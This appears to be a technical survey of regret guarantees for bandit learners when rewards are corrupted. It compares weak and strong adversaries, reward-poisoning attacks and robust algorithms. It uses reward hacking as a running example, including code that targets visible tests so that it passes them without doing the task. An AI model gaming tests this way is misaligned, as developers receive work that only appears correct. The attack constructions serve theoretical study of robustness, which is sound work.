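# Regret guarantees when reward corruption adapts to the policy being learned

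## Bandits, regret and rewards that can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever brought in more. Theorists judge such a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects over a whole run than it would have by always playing the best action. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss. The classical bounds assume that rewards are noisy but right on average, while more recent work lets some of them be wrong. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model in which an adversary alters some rewards before the learner sees them. The model was motivated by click fraud and fake reviews, where most of the data is sound and someone tampers with the rest.

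Errors can also come from the scoring rule. A developer who trains a language model to write code may reward any program that passes a set of tests, and some programs pass the tests without doing the job. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training of this kind, in which a verifier (here a program that accepts or rejects each output) supplies the reward. Other things equal, the larger the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones, the more strongly training pushes toward more of them, though other features of the model can cancel that push. The errors accumulate because the learner is getting better at collecting reward, not because anyone is tampering with it. To say what a regret bound guarantees when the learner's own progress increases the error in its rewards, one has to distinguish the true reward, which the designer intends, from the observed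 reward, which the learner receives.

### The bandit problem and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a protocol in which a learner has K actions and T rounds. Each round, the learner picks one action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that action's fixed distribution. It does not see the rewards the other actions would have given. A doctor treating a stream of patients is in roughly this position, since she sees how a patient fares on the drug she chose but not how the same patient would have fared on another.

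This creates a tension between exploration (trying actions to learn about them) and exploitation (playing the action that looks best so far). A crude solution is to try every action a fixed number of times and then commit to the one that did best. Even with the best choice of that number, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), because the schedule tries clearly bad actions as often as nearly optimal ones before committing.

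Write μ(a) for the true mean reward of action a, and μ* for the mean of the best action. The gap of an action is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a). Regret after T rounds, where a_t is the action in round t and n(a) counts how often the learner played a, is

R(T) = μ*·T − Σ_t μ(a_t) = Σ_a Δ(a)·n(a).

The right-hand side is a count of mistakes, each weighted by how bad it was.

Many authors call this quantity pseudo-regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses "regret" alone for realised regret, which is what the best single action would have paid on the actual draws minus what the learner got. If two actions have identical means, pseudo-regret is zero whichever one the learner chooses. Yet after T rounds one of the two will have paid more by luck, typically by an amount of order √T, and this luck adds to realised regret. This is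 why a logarithmic bound is possible for pseudo-regret, while expected realised regret cannot in general go below order √T.

In either version, the most important property is how fast regret grows with T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. A regret of 2√T is a loss of 0.02 per round after ten thousand rounds and 0.002 after a million. The learner may keep making mistakes forever, but they have to become rare or trivial. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing a fixed average amount per round no matter how much data it collects, which is what theorists mean by failure to learn.

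### Elimination with confidence intervals

Slivkins derives the standard rates from an algorithm called successive elimination. The learner plays all remaining actions in rotation and keeps an average of the rewards from each. After n plays of an action, its true mean lies within r = √(2 log T / n) of that average with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴, by Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average of independent draws is likely to differ from its mean). This range is the action's confidence interval, and the learner permanently drops an action once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. An action with gap Δ can remain only while its interval overlaps that of the best action, which requires Δ ≤ 4r, and solving for n gives at most about 32 log T / Δ² plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the action's total contribution is of order log T / Δ. With a gap of 0.1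 and a million rounds, the bound is about 44,000 plays and a regret of 4,400, compared with 100,000 for playing the worse action in every round.

The bound grows without limit as the gap goes to zero, but each play of an action with a tiny gap adds almost no regret. For any threshold ε, actions with gaps below ε add at most εT regret in total, and actions with gaps above ε add at most the order of K log T / ε. Setting the two equal gives a bound of order √(KT log T) that holds whatever the gaps are.

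Neither rate can be improved much. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some bandit. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reproduce a 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins, which shows that a learner that does well on every bandit must still incur regret of order log T.

This efficiency also makes the learner vulnerable to corruption. It decides which action to keep after a number of plays that grows only logarithmically with T, and it never returns to an action it has dropped. Lykouris and colleagues observe that an adversary who corrupts the first O(log T) rounds can get the best action eliminated, after which regret grows linearly.

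Once rewards can be wrong, the definition of regret must specify which rewards to count. Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupted ones, because in their model the learner actually earns the altered reward. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the true means instead, and say that regret on corrupted rewards is arguably the wrong notion for the cases that motivated the model. For example, a platform has no interest in clicks from a botnet. Some algorithms built for rewards that an adversary sets also keep regret on the observed rewards at order √T, however much corruption there is. They can do so because gains on corrupted rounds, which are worth nothing to the designer, can offset losses on clean ones.

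Regret on observed rewards differs from regret on true rewards by at most a constant multiple of the total corruption, which a corruption budget limits. Either definition works when that total is small. But if it grows in proportion to T, a learner can have no regret on observed rewards and linear regret on true ones, so only regret on true rewards is informative for reward hacking.

### Policies and Markov decision processes

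In a bandit, nothing carries over from one round to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, such as the position of a robot or the contents of a file, and the learner's action affects both the reward and the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A bandit is an MDP with one state, so a policy is just one probability for each of the K actions.

Training a language model on single answers is close to a bandit problem. Moya and colleagues treat each prompt as a fresh draw from the environment and the entire response as one action. The set of possible responses is enormous, but no response affects which prompt comes next.

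Regret extends to MDPs with a different benchmark. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) compare the learner's total reward with T times the best long-run average reward that any policy achieves. They state that play converges to the optimum if and only if regret grows sublinearly.

States create a difficulty even when the rewards are correct. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, repeats an example of Marcus Hutter's in which the first action leads either to heaven (reward 1 forever) or to hell (reward 0 forever), and two possible worlds differ in which action leads where. Whatever the learner does first, it has linear regret in one of the two worlds, and nothing it learns afterwards can help. Sublinear regret is possible only where the learner can recover from its mistakes. Boone and Maillard therefore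 assume that the learner can get from any state to any other in finite expected time.

A related problem arises in bandits whose rewards depend on earlier play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the comparison with a fixed action then becomes ambiguous, because the rewards might have been different had the learner played that action all along. Policy regret is meant to address this ambiguity.

### Reward hacking

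Regret describes a learner. Whether a reward is open to exploitation is a question about the reward and the set of policies, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected true return of policy π, meaning the total true reward it collects, with later rewards discounted, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected observed return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

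Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

The observed and true rewards rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite order. Reward hacking happens when optimisation moves from π to π′.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the observed reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. If the observed reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

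However, that safety can fail if the robot is allowed to randomise. A policy that cleans the attic half of the time and otherwise cleans nothing beats one that always cleans only the kitchen by 0.5 to 0 under the observed reward, but loses by 0.5 to 1 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and action. If two linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls, so a small change of policy can raise one return while lowering the other. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a non-constant reward that orders them differently from the true reward and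 is still unhackable.

By this standard nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. In one of their examples, a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing robot's reward hackable, but no robot will stumble on that policy while learning to wash dishes. If a reward is hackable, a bad path exists, but training may not take it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't determine whether the trained policy does well or badly.

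For training runs, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a more observable sign, a step at which observed return rises and true return falls. Wahi does not treat this as a complete definition, since a policy may exploit an error from the outset, or raise its score while true performance stays flat. To separate these cases, he tracks the difference Ĵ(π) − J(π) and compares it with the same difference for the policy before training. Any increase is error added by optimisation.

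The size of that difference alone can be misleading, though, because errors do harm when they vary across actions. If the observed reward is the true reward plus a constant, every reward is wrong but the policies are still ranked correctly.

### An honest action and an exploit

A bandit with two actions is enough to show the problem. The observed reward is right on average for one action, the honest one, and far too high for the other, the exploit.

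| Action | True mean | Observed mean | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

For example, a model that writes code might have two actions. The honest action is a real attempt at the task, which works 60% of the time and passes the tests exactly when it works. The exploit is a program that targets the visible tests. It passes them 90% of the time and does the task 20% of the time.

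These two rewards are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, with the honest action as π and the exploit as π′. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the same structure, in which a bad output scores above the best one, as the familiar kind of reward error that can lead to hacking. The error is confined to the exploit, so a learner that never plays it receives rewards that are correct on average, and wrong rewards become more frequent as the learner plays the exploit more often.

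Successive elimination does badly here even though it works as designed. Its averages converge to 0.6 and 0.9, its confidence intervals cover those values, and it discards the honest action. It receives the same rewards as it would in a bandit where the second action really was better.

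## Corruption fixed before or after the action is seen

No learner could do well if every reward could be arbitrarily wrong, so a theorem about wrong rewards has to limit the errors. The usual limit is a corruption budget, which caps the total difference between true and observed rewards over the run. The theorem is proved against an adversary that uses the budget wherever it hurts the learner most, so the bound also holds for errors from any other source with the same total. With the same budget, an adversary that must choose its changes before the learner draws an action can do much less damage than one that sees the action first.

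### Two ways to count the errors

Let r_t(a) be the true reward that action a would pay in round t, and r̃_t(a) the reward the learner would observe if it played a. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round has four steps. The learner chooses a probability for each action. Chance then determines a true reward for every action. The adversary, who knows those rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces the rewards with others of its choosing. Only then does the learner draw its action a_t and observe r̃_t(a_t). This is weak corruption, and its total is

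C∞ = Σ_t max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|.

Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. both call this adversary "adaptive", which is easy to misread. The adversary can adapt to past rounds and to the learner's action probabilities, but not to the action drawn in the current round.

In strong corruption, the learner draws first. The adversary sees the action and its true reward, and then decides what the learner will observe. The rewards of the other actions never come up, so the total counts only the actions played:

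C = Σ_t |r̃_t(a_t) − r_t(a_t)|.

For any one set of errors, C is at most C∞, which may give the impression that strong corruption is the milder problem. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, warn against this reading. An adversary who sees the draw never wastes anything on an action that the learner did not play, so the same budget goes much further. (Their own labels differ: they call the adversary behind weak corruption "medium", and keep "weak" for one that ignores the learner altogether.)

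The two counts can differ in the example of the honest action and the exploit, where the exploit's reward is on average 0.7 too high. Over 10,000 rounds, C∞ reaches about 7,000 even if the learner never plays the exploit. The strong count rises by about 0.7 each time the learner plays the exploit, so it passes 100 after about 143 plays. If the learner keeps playing the exploit, the strong count grows in proportion to T.

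### Why random sampling protects the learner

If the learner's algorithm is deterministic, it makes no difference whether the adversary fixes the corruption before or after seeing the action. The adversary can predict the next action, corrupt only that action's reward, and use no more corruption than if it had waited. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about deterministic algorithms in general, and it applies to successive elimination with its fixed rotation.

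Randomising makes a learner harder to corrupt if the adversary must fix the corruption before seeing the action. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds the learner plays an unpromising action with probability 1%, or about 100 times. If the adversary adds 1 to that action's reward in 500 rounds, the learner plays the action in about 5 of them, and its average reward over the 100 plays rises by about 0.05. An adversary who sees the action first can produce the same rise with a total corruption of 5 rather than 500.

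Suppose the learner plays an action with probability q in each of N rounds, giving about qN plays, and a weak adversary applies total corruption C∞ to that action. About q·C∞ of the corruption reaches the learner, which shifts the average over those plays by about C∞/N. Because q cancels, rarely played actions are no easier to distort than frequently played ones. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, corruption shifts the estimate by at most 2C∞/N plus a term for sampling noise. Under strong corruption, the shift can be C/(qN), which is 1/q times as large. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes an adversary that achieves this by corrupting only the rounds in which the learner draws an action it rarely samples.

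### From a multiplied to an added cost

Lykouris and colleagues turned this protection into an algorithm by running two copies of successive elimination side by side. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy learns only from its own rounds. The adversary cannot tell which copy the learner is about to use, so the slow copy receives an expected total corruption of about 1. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to handle this amount. The fast copy must also eliminate any action that the slow copy eliminates. When the total corruption is unknown, they run about log T copies and use copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so that at least one copy is used rarely enough to tolerate the corruption.

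The drawback is the waiting time. The copy that is slow enough runs in only about one round in C∞, and until it eliminates a bad action, the adversary may have fooled the faster copies into playing that action every time. If the slow copy needs about 1/Δ² plays to eliminate it, the fast copies may play it K·C∞ times as often in the meantime. Each play costs Δ, so the action contributes about K·C∞/Δ to the regret. The full bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is of order

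Σ_{a≠a*} [K·C∞·log(KT/δ) + log T]·log(KT/δ) / Δ(a),

where a* is the best action. Corruption multiplies the ordinary cost of learning. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the corruption term comes to 90,000 before the logarithms.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, divides the run into epochs whose length grows roughly fourfold each time. At the end of an epoch, the learner estimates every action's gap, and in the next one it plays each action a number of times proportional to one over the square of its estimated gap. It never drops an action for good, and each set of estimates uses only rewards from the epoch just finished, so early corruption fades. Their bound is of order

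K·C∞ + Σ_{a≠a*} log T · log((K/δ)·log T) / Δ(a).

Corruption of C∞ in an epoch of N rounds biases an estimate by about C∞/N, which is enough to make the learner badly overplay an action only if the action's true gap is of that size or smaller. The next epoch can include about N plays of that action, each adding up to about C∞/N regret. The total is about C∞, so the gap disappears from the corruption term. Every action can cause this much regret, which gives the factor of K. For ten actions and a corruption budget of 100, the corruption term is now 1,000.

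Later papers sometimes restate these results differently. Wang and colleagues give the 2018 corruption term with one fewer logarithm, which matches a variant that Lykouris and colleagues state for pseudo-regret. In one passage, Wang and colleagues also give Gupta and colleagues' corruption term as C∞, omitting the factor K in the theorem.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order C∞. Gupta and colleagues show this with two actions whose rewards are always 0 and 1, and an adversary who swaps the rewards with probability 1/2 in each of the first 2C∞ rounds. The learner cannot tell the actions apart in those rounds and plays the wrong one about half the time. This left a factor of K between the lower bound and BARBAR's guarantee, and BARBAR can actually incur that factor. If one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, an adversary can use its whole budget to make them all look equal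 for a single epoch. BARBAR then makes the next epoch K times as long and plays every action about C∞ times.

In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) remove the factor by fixing the length of each epoch in advance, so the adversary cannot lengthen it. Their method gives leftover rounds to the action that looked best in the previous epoch. Regret is of order C∞ + Σ log²T/Δ(a), plus a term that does not grow with T. They present this as the answer to Gupta and colleagues' open question, though their table lists a 2021 method by Zimmert and Seldin with an equally good corruption term and one fewer logarithm. Unlike Hu and Chen's method, that one has to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

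A result about policy gradients is closer to how developers train language models. A policy-gradient method does not eliminate anything. It adjusts the action probabilities directly after each reward, raising those of actions that paid well. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse an existing method of this kind called SAMBA. Call the action with the highest probability the leader. When the learner plays some other action, with probability p, and receives reward R, that probability rises by α·p·R, where α is the step size. When the learner plays the leader, the probabilities of the other actions fall. On average over the draw, the probability of a trailing action changes by

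α·p²·(its observed mean − the leader's observed mean),

so it gains ground exactly when its observed rewards are better.

Liu and colleagues prove regret of order K·log T/Δ + C∞/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, without the learner knowing the budget. The next set of probabilities depends only on the current set and the latest action and reward, so each error enters the calculation once, and an error of size c takes on the order of c rounds to undo. They call the result asymptotically optimal, which is fair for its growth in T and C∞, but the corruption term is worse than Hu and Chen's by a factor of 1/Δ. The proof also requires a step size below Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the mean of the best action, so the learner has to know something about the gap to set it. If the best action has mean 0.6, the step size must be below 0.2 for a gap of 0.1 and below about 0.017 for a gap of 0.01.

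The method needs a corruption budget that stays small relative to T. In the example with the exploit, when the honest action leads, the exploit's probability drifts upward by 0.3·α·p² per round because its observed mean is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the honest action. The method would recover from a few such errors, but this one recurs whenever the learner plays the exploit.

### Attacks by an adversary who sees the draw

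An adversary that sees the learner's action before corrupting the reward has an obvious attack. It intervenes only when the learner plays the best action, lowering that action's reward below the second-best action's. The learner soon estimates that the best action is poor and stops playing it, so the adversary stops corrupting rewards. Wang and colleagues contrast this with weak corruption, where the adversary would have to corrupt the best action's reward in all T rounds to guarantee the same effect.

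Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, calculated how much corruption an attacker needs to make a learner settle on a particular inferior action, the target. If the attacker knows the true means, it can subtract just enough from the rewards of every other action to put their means slightly below the target's. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary bandit in which the target is best. If its regret is logarithmic on every such bandit, it plays the other actions only O(log T) times, and the attacker changes rewards only on those plays.

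If successive elimination is choosing between two actions with true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, an attacker can mislead it by replacing every reward of the better action with 0. The worse action then appears better by 0.2, and in a run of a million rounds the algorithm needs at most about 11,000 plays of each action before it eliminates the better one. The total corruption is at most about 6,600, and the learner's regret is at least 395,000 out of a possible 400,000.

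Real attackers would not know the actions' mean rewards, so Jun and colleagues designed attacks that estimate them during the attack. They tested these on two standard algorithms, ε-greedy, which plays the best-looking action except for occasional random trials, and UCB, which plays the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. In both cases, the total corruption grew logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. In a simulation with two actions whose means differed by 0.1, ε-greedy played the worse one 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, and 6 times without it. UCB played the worse action in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, and 156 times without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total corruption needed to mislead UCB to order √(log T), and proved the first lower bound on the corruption such an attack requires.

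The attacks of Jun and colleagues depend on the details of the learner's algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave an attack that works without knowing the algorithm. The attacker keeps its own averages of the true rewards and uses them to compute, for each non-target action, a cautious upper estimate of how much its mean reward exceeds the target's. It subtracts that amount from the reward whenever the learner plays the action. With high probability, this succeeds against any algorithm with O(log T) regret, using O(log T) total corruption. In simulations against UCB, it used much more corruption than the tailored attack. The theorem covers only algorithms with logarithmic regret on clean rewards, which a learner can choose to give up, so Liu and Shroff's conclusion that no good bandit algorithm can survive such an attack is too strong as a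 general statement.

Algorithms designed for rewards that an adversary sets are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any such algorithm that has sublinear regret choose a target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds, again with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. This result is consistent with the algorithms' regret guarantees, which concern only observed rewards.

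All of these attacks exploit the fact that a learner with low clean regret settles its choice on few observations of the losing actions, so an adversary who sees the draw needs to corrupt only those. Let R be the most regret that the learner suffers on any clean bandit, and let Δ be the true gap between the best action and the target. The attacker lowers the best action's reward by s > Δ whenever it is played, so the target appears better by s − Δ. The learner behaves as it would in a clean bandit with that gap, and therefore plays the best action at most R/(s − Δ) times. The total corruption is at most s·R/(s − Δ), which is 3R for means of 0.6 and 0.2 and s = 0.6. Wang and colleagues, adapting a result from Zuo and others, show more generally that if an algorithm has regret R without corruption, an attack with a budget of order R can force linear regret.

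How this applies to reward hacking depends on whether the error raises or lowers a reward. The attacks that need little total corruption all make a good action look worse than it is. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker could also raise the target action's reward, but would then have to corrupt it every time the learner played it, which is nearly every round, so the total corruption would grow linearly in T. Reward hacking is an error of this second kind, since the exploit's reward is too high on every play, but it is still common because no attacker has to supply the corruption.

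### Widening the intervals by C/N

A learner that knows the budget can defend itself by allowing for the worst. After N plays of an action, the most that strong corruption can have done is to spend all of C on those N plays, which would move the average by C/N. Wang and colleagues therefore run successive elimination with confidence intervals of radius

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N.

Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed this widening for weak corruption. It carries over because the argument does not use randomness. If the true budget is at most the C that the learner assumes, then with high probability the interval contains the true mean and the learner does not eliminate the best action.

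A bad action now lasts until both parts of the radius are small compared with its gap. That takes the usual log T/Δ² plays or so for the first part and about C/Δ for the second, so the action contributes about log T/Δ + C, and over all actions the regret is of order

Σ_{a≠a*} log T/Δ(a) + K·C.

The corresponding theorem of Lykouris and colleagues had C/Δ(a) in place of C for each action. Wang and colleagues present removing the gap as an improvement, although Lykouris and colleagues had remarked near the end of their paper that it was possible. A variant that stops eliminating actions after a set number of plays has regret of order √(KT·log T) + K·C regardless of the gaps.

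Here the factor K is unavoidable, unlike under weak corruption. Wang and colleagues prove this with K possible bandits. In each, a different action gives a small reward ε in every round and all others give 0, without noise. Whenever the learner plays the rewarding action, the adversary changes the reward to 0, and it has enough budget to do this C/ε times. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros in all K bandits. After (K/2)·(C/ε) rounds, at least half of the actions have each been played at most C/ε times, so any of them could be the rewarding one. If one of them is, the learner has lost ε in nearly every round so far, for a total regret of order K·C.

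An adversary that sees the action gets K times the effect because it uses its corruption budget only in rounds where the learner tries the right action. A weak adversary would have to zero that action's reward in every round, so it would exhaust its budget K times sooner if the learner spread its plays evenly across the K actions.

A learner that prepares for a corruption budget of C takes longer to discard bad actions, which adds about K·C to its regret even when nobody attacks. This is consistent with the result that an attack always succeeds if its budget is of the order of the learner's clean regret. A learner that knows the budget can raise its clean regret just enough that a successful attack would exceed that budget.

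### When the learner does not know the budget

If the total corruption exceeds the amount the learner prepared for, elimination with widened confidence intervals can discard the best action and suffer linear regret. Random sampling lets BARBAR and related algorithms work without knowing C∞, but it doesn't help when the adversary sees the sampled action before choosing the corruption.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm starts cautiously and relaxes over time. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. The corruption budget it assumes is capped at √T/K and otherwise halves with each phase. Early phases need the most protection because they are short, so a given amount of corruption could distort their averages badly. Once the assumed budget falls below the true C, the algorithm may eliminate the best action, but only in favour of one that looked better over a long phase. If that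 phase had L rounds, that action's true mean is within about 2KC/L of the best.

This is also where the square of C comes from. The assumed budget halves while the phases double, so once the assumption fails there are at most about C·L rounds left. Losing 2KC/L in each of them comes to order K·C². Up to logarithms, the regret is

√(KT) + K·C².

Low-budget attacks rule out a milder dependence on C. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every C, with α between 1/2 and 1. Its regret without corruption is at most of order T^α, so an attack with a budget of order T^α can force linear regret. At that budget the guarantee is T^α + T^(αβ), which holds only if T^(αβ) is at least of order T, so β ≥ 1/α. An algorithm with regret √T in the absence of corruption must therefore have a corruption term of at least order C², which the phased algorithm achieves. By the same reasoning,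 no algorithm can guarantee regret that is polylogarithmic in T plus a fixed power of C, whereas under weak corruption Hu and Chen obtain log²T plus C∞.

Under the rule, a learner can tolerate more corruption if it accepts higher clean regret. Wang and colleagues give such an algorithm, which runs many copies of widened elimination with different assumed budgets and learns which one to follow. Its regret is of order √(KC)·T^(2/3), which is worse than √T when there is little corruption but still sublinear for budgets well above √T. They therefore note that a budget of √T is enough for linear regret in their phased algorithm, but that their lower bounds allow other algorithms to have a different threshold below T.

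*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports simulations of the attack of Jun and colleagues with a budget of 25. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each action, given the rewards so far, and plays the action with the highest draw. Under attack, the regret of the ordinary algorithms climbed throughout the run, while the regret of the robust versions levelled off after the early rounds, whether or not they knew the budget. The experimenters chose a budget below the level at which the robust version that doesn't know the budget would fail, so the result is weak evidence about larger budgets.

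The distinction between known and unknown budgets remains in more general models, where rewards depend on features of the action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* assumes that the learner knows the budget C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that overestimating C is safe, though it can raise the bound, and that no algorithm can in general keep the known-budget rate for every unknown C when the adversary sees the action. A general method works without knowing C, but it requires the adversary to commit to the corruption before the action is drawn.

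### Ten thousand rounds with a budget of 100

The table gives each bound, without constants and logarithms, for two actions, 10,000 rounds, and corruption budgets of 100 and 10. The larger budget equals √T and is 1% of the largest possible total. The row for weak corruption uses a form of Hu and Chen's bound that holds for any gap.

| Corruption | Budget | Bound | Budget of 10 | Budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
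| Weak | Unknown | √(KT) + C∞ | 151 | 241 |
| Strong | Known | √(KT) + K·C | 161 | 341 |
| Strong | Unknown | √(KT) + K·C² | 341 | 20,141 |
| Strong | Unknown | √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 2,076 | 6,564 |

No learner can lose more than 10,000 in this setting, so the third bound guarantees nothing at a budget of 100. These figures show only how the bounds grow. With the constants from Wang and colleagues' proof, even the known-budget theorem guarantees nothing at this horizon for a gap of 0.4, because the learner may play each action more than 9,000 times before eliminating it.

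An adversary who sees each action and its reward before corrupting the reward can force linear regret with a budget below √T. Suppose two actions have true means of 0.6 and 0.2, rewards are 0 or 1, and T = 10,000. A learner that knows nothing about the budget tries each action √T = 100 times and commits to the one with the higher average. On clean rewards, it almost always chooses the better action and has a regret of 40. The adversary turns every success of the better action into a failure during the trial, which takes about 60 units of corruption. The learner then observes averages of 0 and roughly 0.2, commits to the worse action, and ends with a regret of 3,960 out of a possible 4,000. The same attack works for any larger T, using about 0.6·√T units of corruption to cause a regret close to 0.4·T.

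A learner that knew C to be 100 would not decide after 100 plays, because C/N would be 1 and the interval would cover the whole range of rewards. If the noise in the averages is ignored, this learner, running widened elimination with δ = K/T, would keep both actions for about 1,630 plays each while the adversary uses its whole budget. It would then drop the worse action, with a regret of about 650. The same algorithm would have a regret of about 510 without an attack. A learner that could safely assume a budget of zero would have a regret of about 190.

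## Linear rewards, sequential decisions and preference feedback

The bounds for unrelated actions grow with their number K, and they guarantee nothing once K reaches the number of rounds. A recommender system with a million items can easily be in that position. It can only learn if a reward for one action tells it something about the others. In a linear bandit, the simplest model of this kind, each action is a vector x of d known features, an unknown vector θ* gives each feature a weight, and the true mean reward of x is the inner product ⟨θ*, x⟩. Every reward is then evidence about θ*, and regret on correct rewards is of order d√T however many actions there are. (The bounds in this section leave out constants and logarithms.)

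Shared parameters also spread errors, because one wrong reward shifts the estimate of θ*, which changes the estimated rewards of actions whose own rewards were always correct. The ordinary bandit is the special case in which the feature vectors are orthogonal, so d = K and the actions share no parameters. Worst-case lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore also hold for linear bandits, with d in place of K.

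### Timing and counting

Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that strong and weak corruption can both be described by an adversary who commits before the action is drawn, with the only difference being which errors count towards the total. Under strong corruption, the adversary sees the action first, but it still follows some rule that assigns a corruption to each action. It could therefore fix a planned corruption ε_t(a) for every action before the draw and apply only the one for the action drawn. The learner would observe the same rewards, so acting after the draw is equivalent to committing beforehand and counting only the corruption applied, Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|. Under weak corruption, the adversary has to set the level of corruption before the draw, which is equivalent to counting the largest planned corruption in each round, Σ_t max_a |ε_t(a)|.

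If the adversary also sees the realised reward before choosing the corruption, as in several of the models below, its list must have an entry for every combination of action and reward.

The equivalence is useful for errors that no adversary chooses. In the bandit with an honest action and an exploit, the list of errors is the same in every round. A theorem about strong corruption covers this error if the learner plays the exploit rarely enough to stay within the corruption budget.

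### Why the dimension costs √d or d

For linear bandits with a fixed θ*, the best possible regret is of order d√T + √d·C∞ under weak corruption and d√T + dC under strong corruption. Liu and colleagues proved the missing upper bound for the weak case, and their proof shows why the corruption term has a factor of √d in one case and d in the other.

Suppose the learner draws m actions from a fixed distribution p and estimates θ* by least squares. Its estimate of the reward of some action b is then an average of the observed rewards, each with a multiplier:

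(1/m)·Σ_t v(a_t)·r_t, where v(a) = bᵀG⁻¹a and G = Σ_a p(a)·aaᵀ.

The learner can choose p to be a G-optimal design, which keeps bᵀG⁻¹b at most d for every action b. Then no multiplier exceeds d in size, and their root mean square is at most √d. An adversary that sees the draw can concentrate its corruption on the rounds with the largest multipliers and shift the estimate by up to dC/m. If the adversary must commit before the draw, the shift depends on the average size of the multiplier and is at most √d·C∞/m.

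With d orthogonal actions, the design plays each equally often. The multiplier for b is d when the learner draws b, which happens in one round in d, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The dimension therefore does not help a weak adversary, which is consistent with the finite-action bounds. The factor of √d appears when there are many more actions than dimensions and the multipliers spread across them. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz showed in 2020 that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general.

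The algorithm eliminates actions in epochs. In each epoch, the learner draws actions from a G-optimal design over the remaining ones, then drops those whose estimates fall below the best by more than the noise plus 2Z/m, where m is the number of rounds in the epoch and Z is √d·C∞ or dC. Epochs double in length, so actions that survive an epoch of m rounds can add about Z/m of regret in each of the next 2m rounds. This adds up to about 2Z per epoch, over roughly log T epochs.

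Earlier elimination methods used the same kind of design but fixed only how many times to play each action, not the order. A learner that plays them in a predictable order loses the better rate. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order d√T + dC∞ on some problem. As with ordinary bandits, an adversary who can predict the next action corrupts only that one, which makes C∞ equal to C. The lower bound of dC from the hard case for strong corruption therefore becomes dC∞.

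A deterministic learner can still achieve regret of d√T + √d·C_sq, where C_sq = √(T·Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²). This third measure depends on how evenly the errors are spread across rounds. An error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds gives C = 100 and C_sq = 100. An error of 1 in 100 of those rounds also gives C = 100, but C_sq is 1,000. A small error that recurs in every round therefore adds only √d to the regret bound per unit of C, while concentrated corruption can add the full factor of d.

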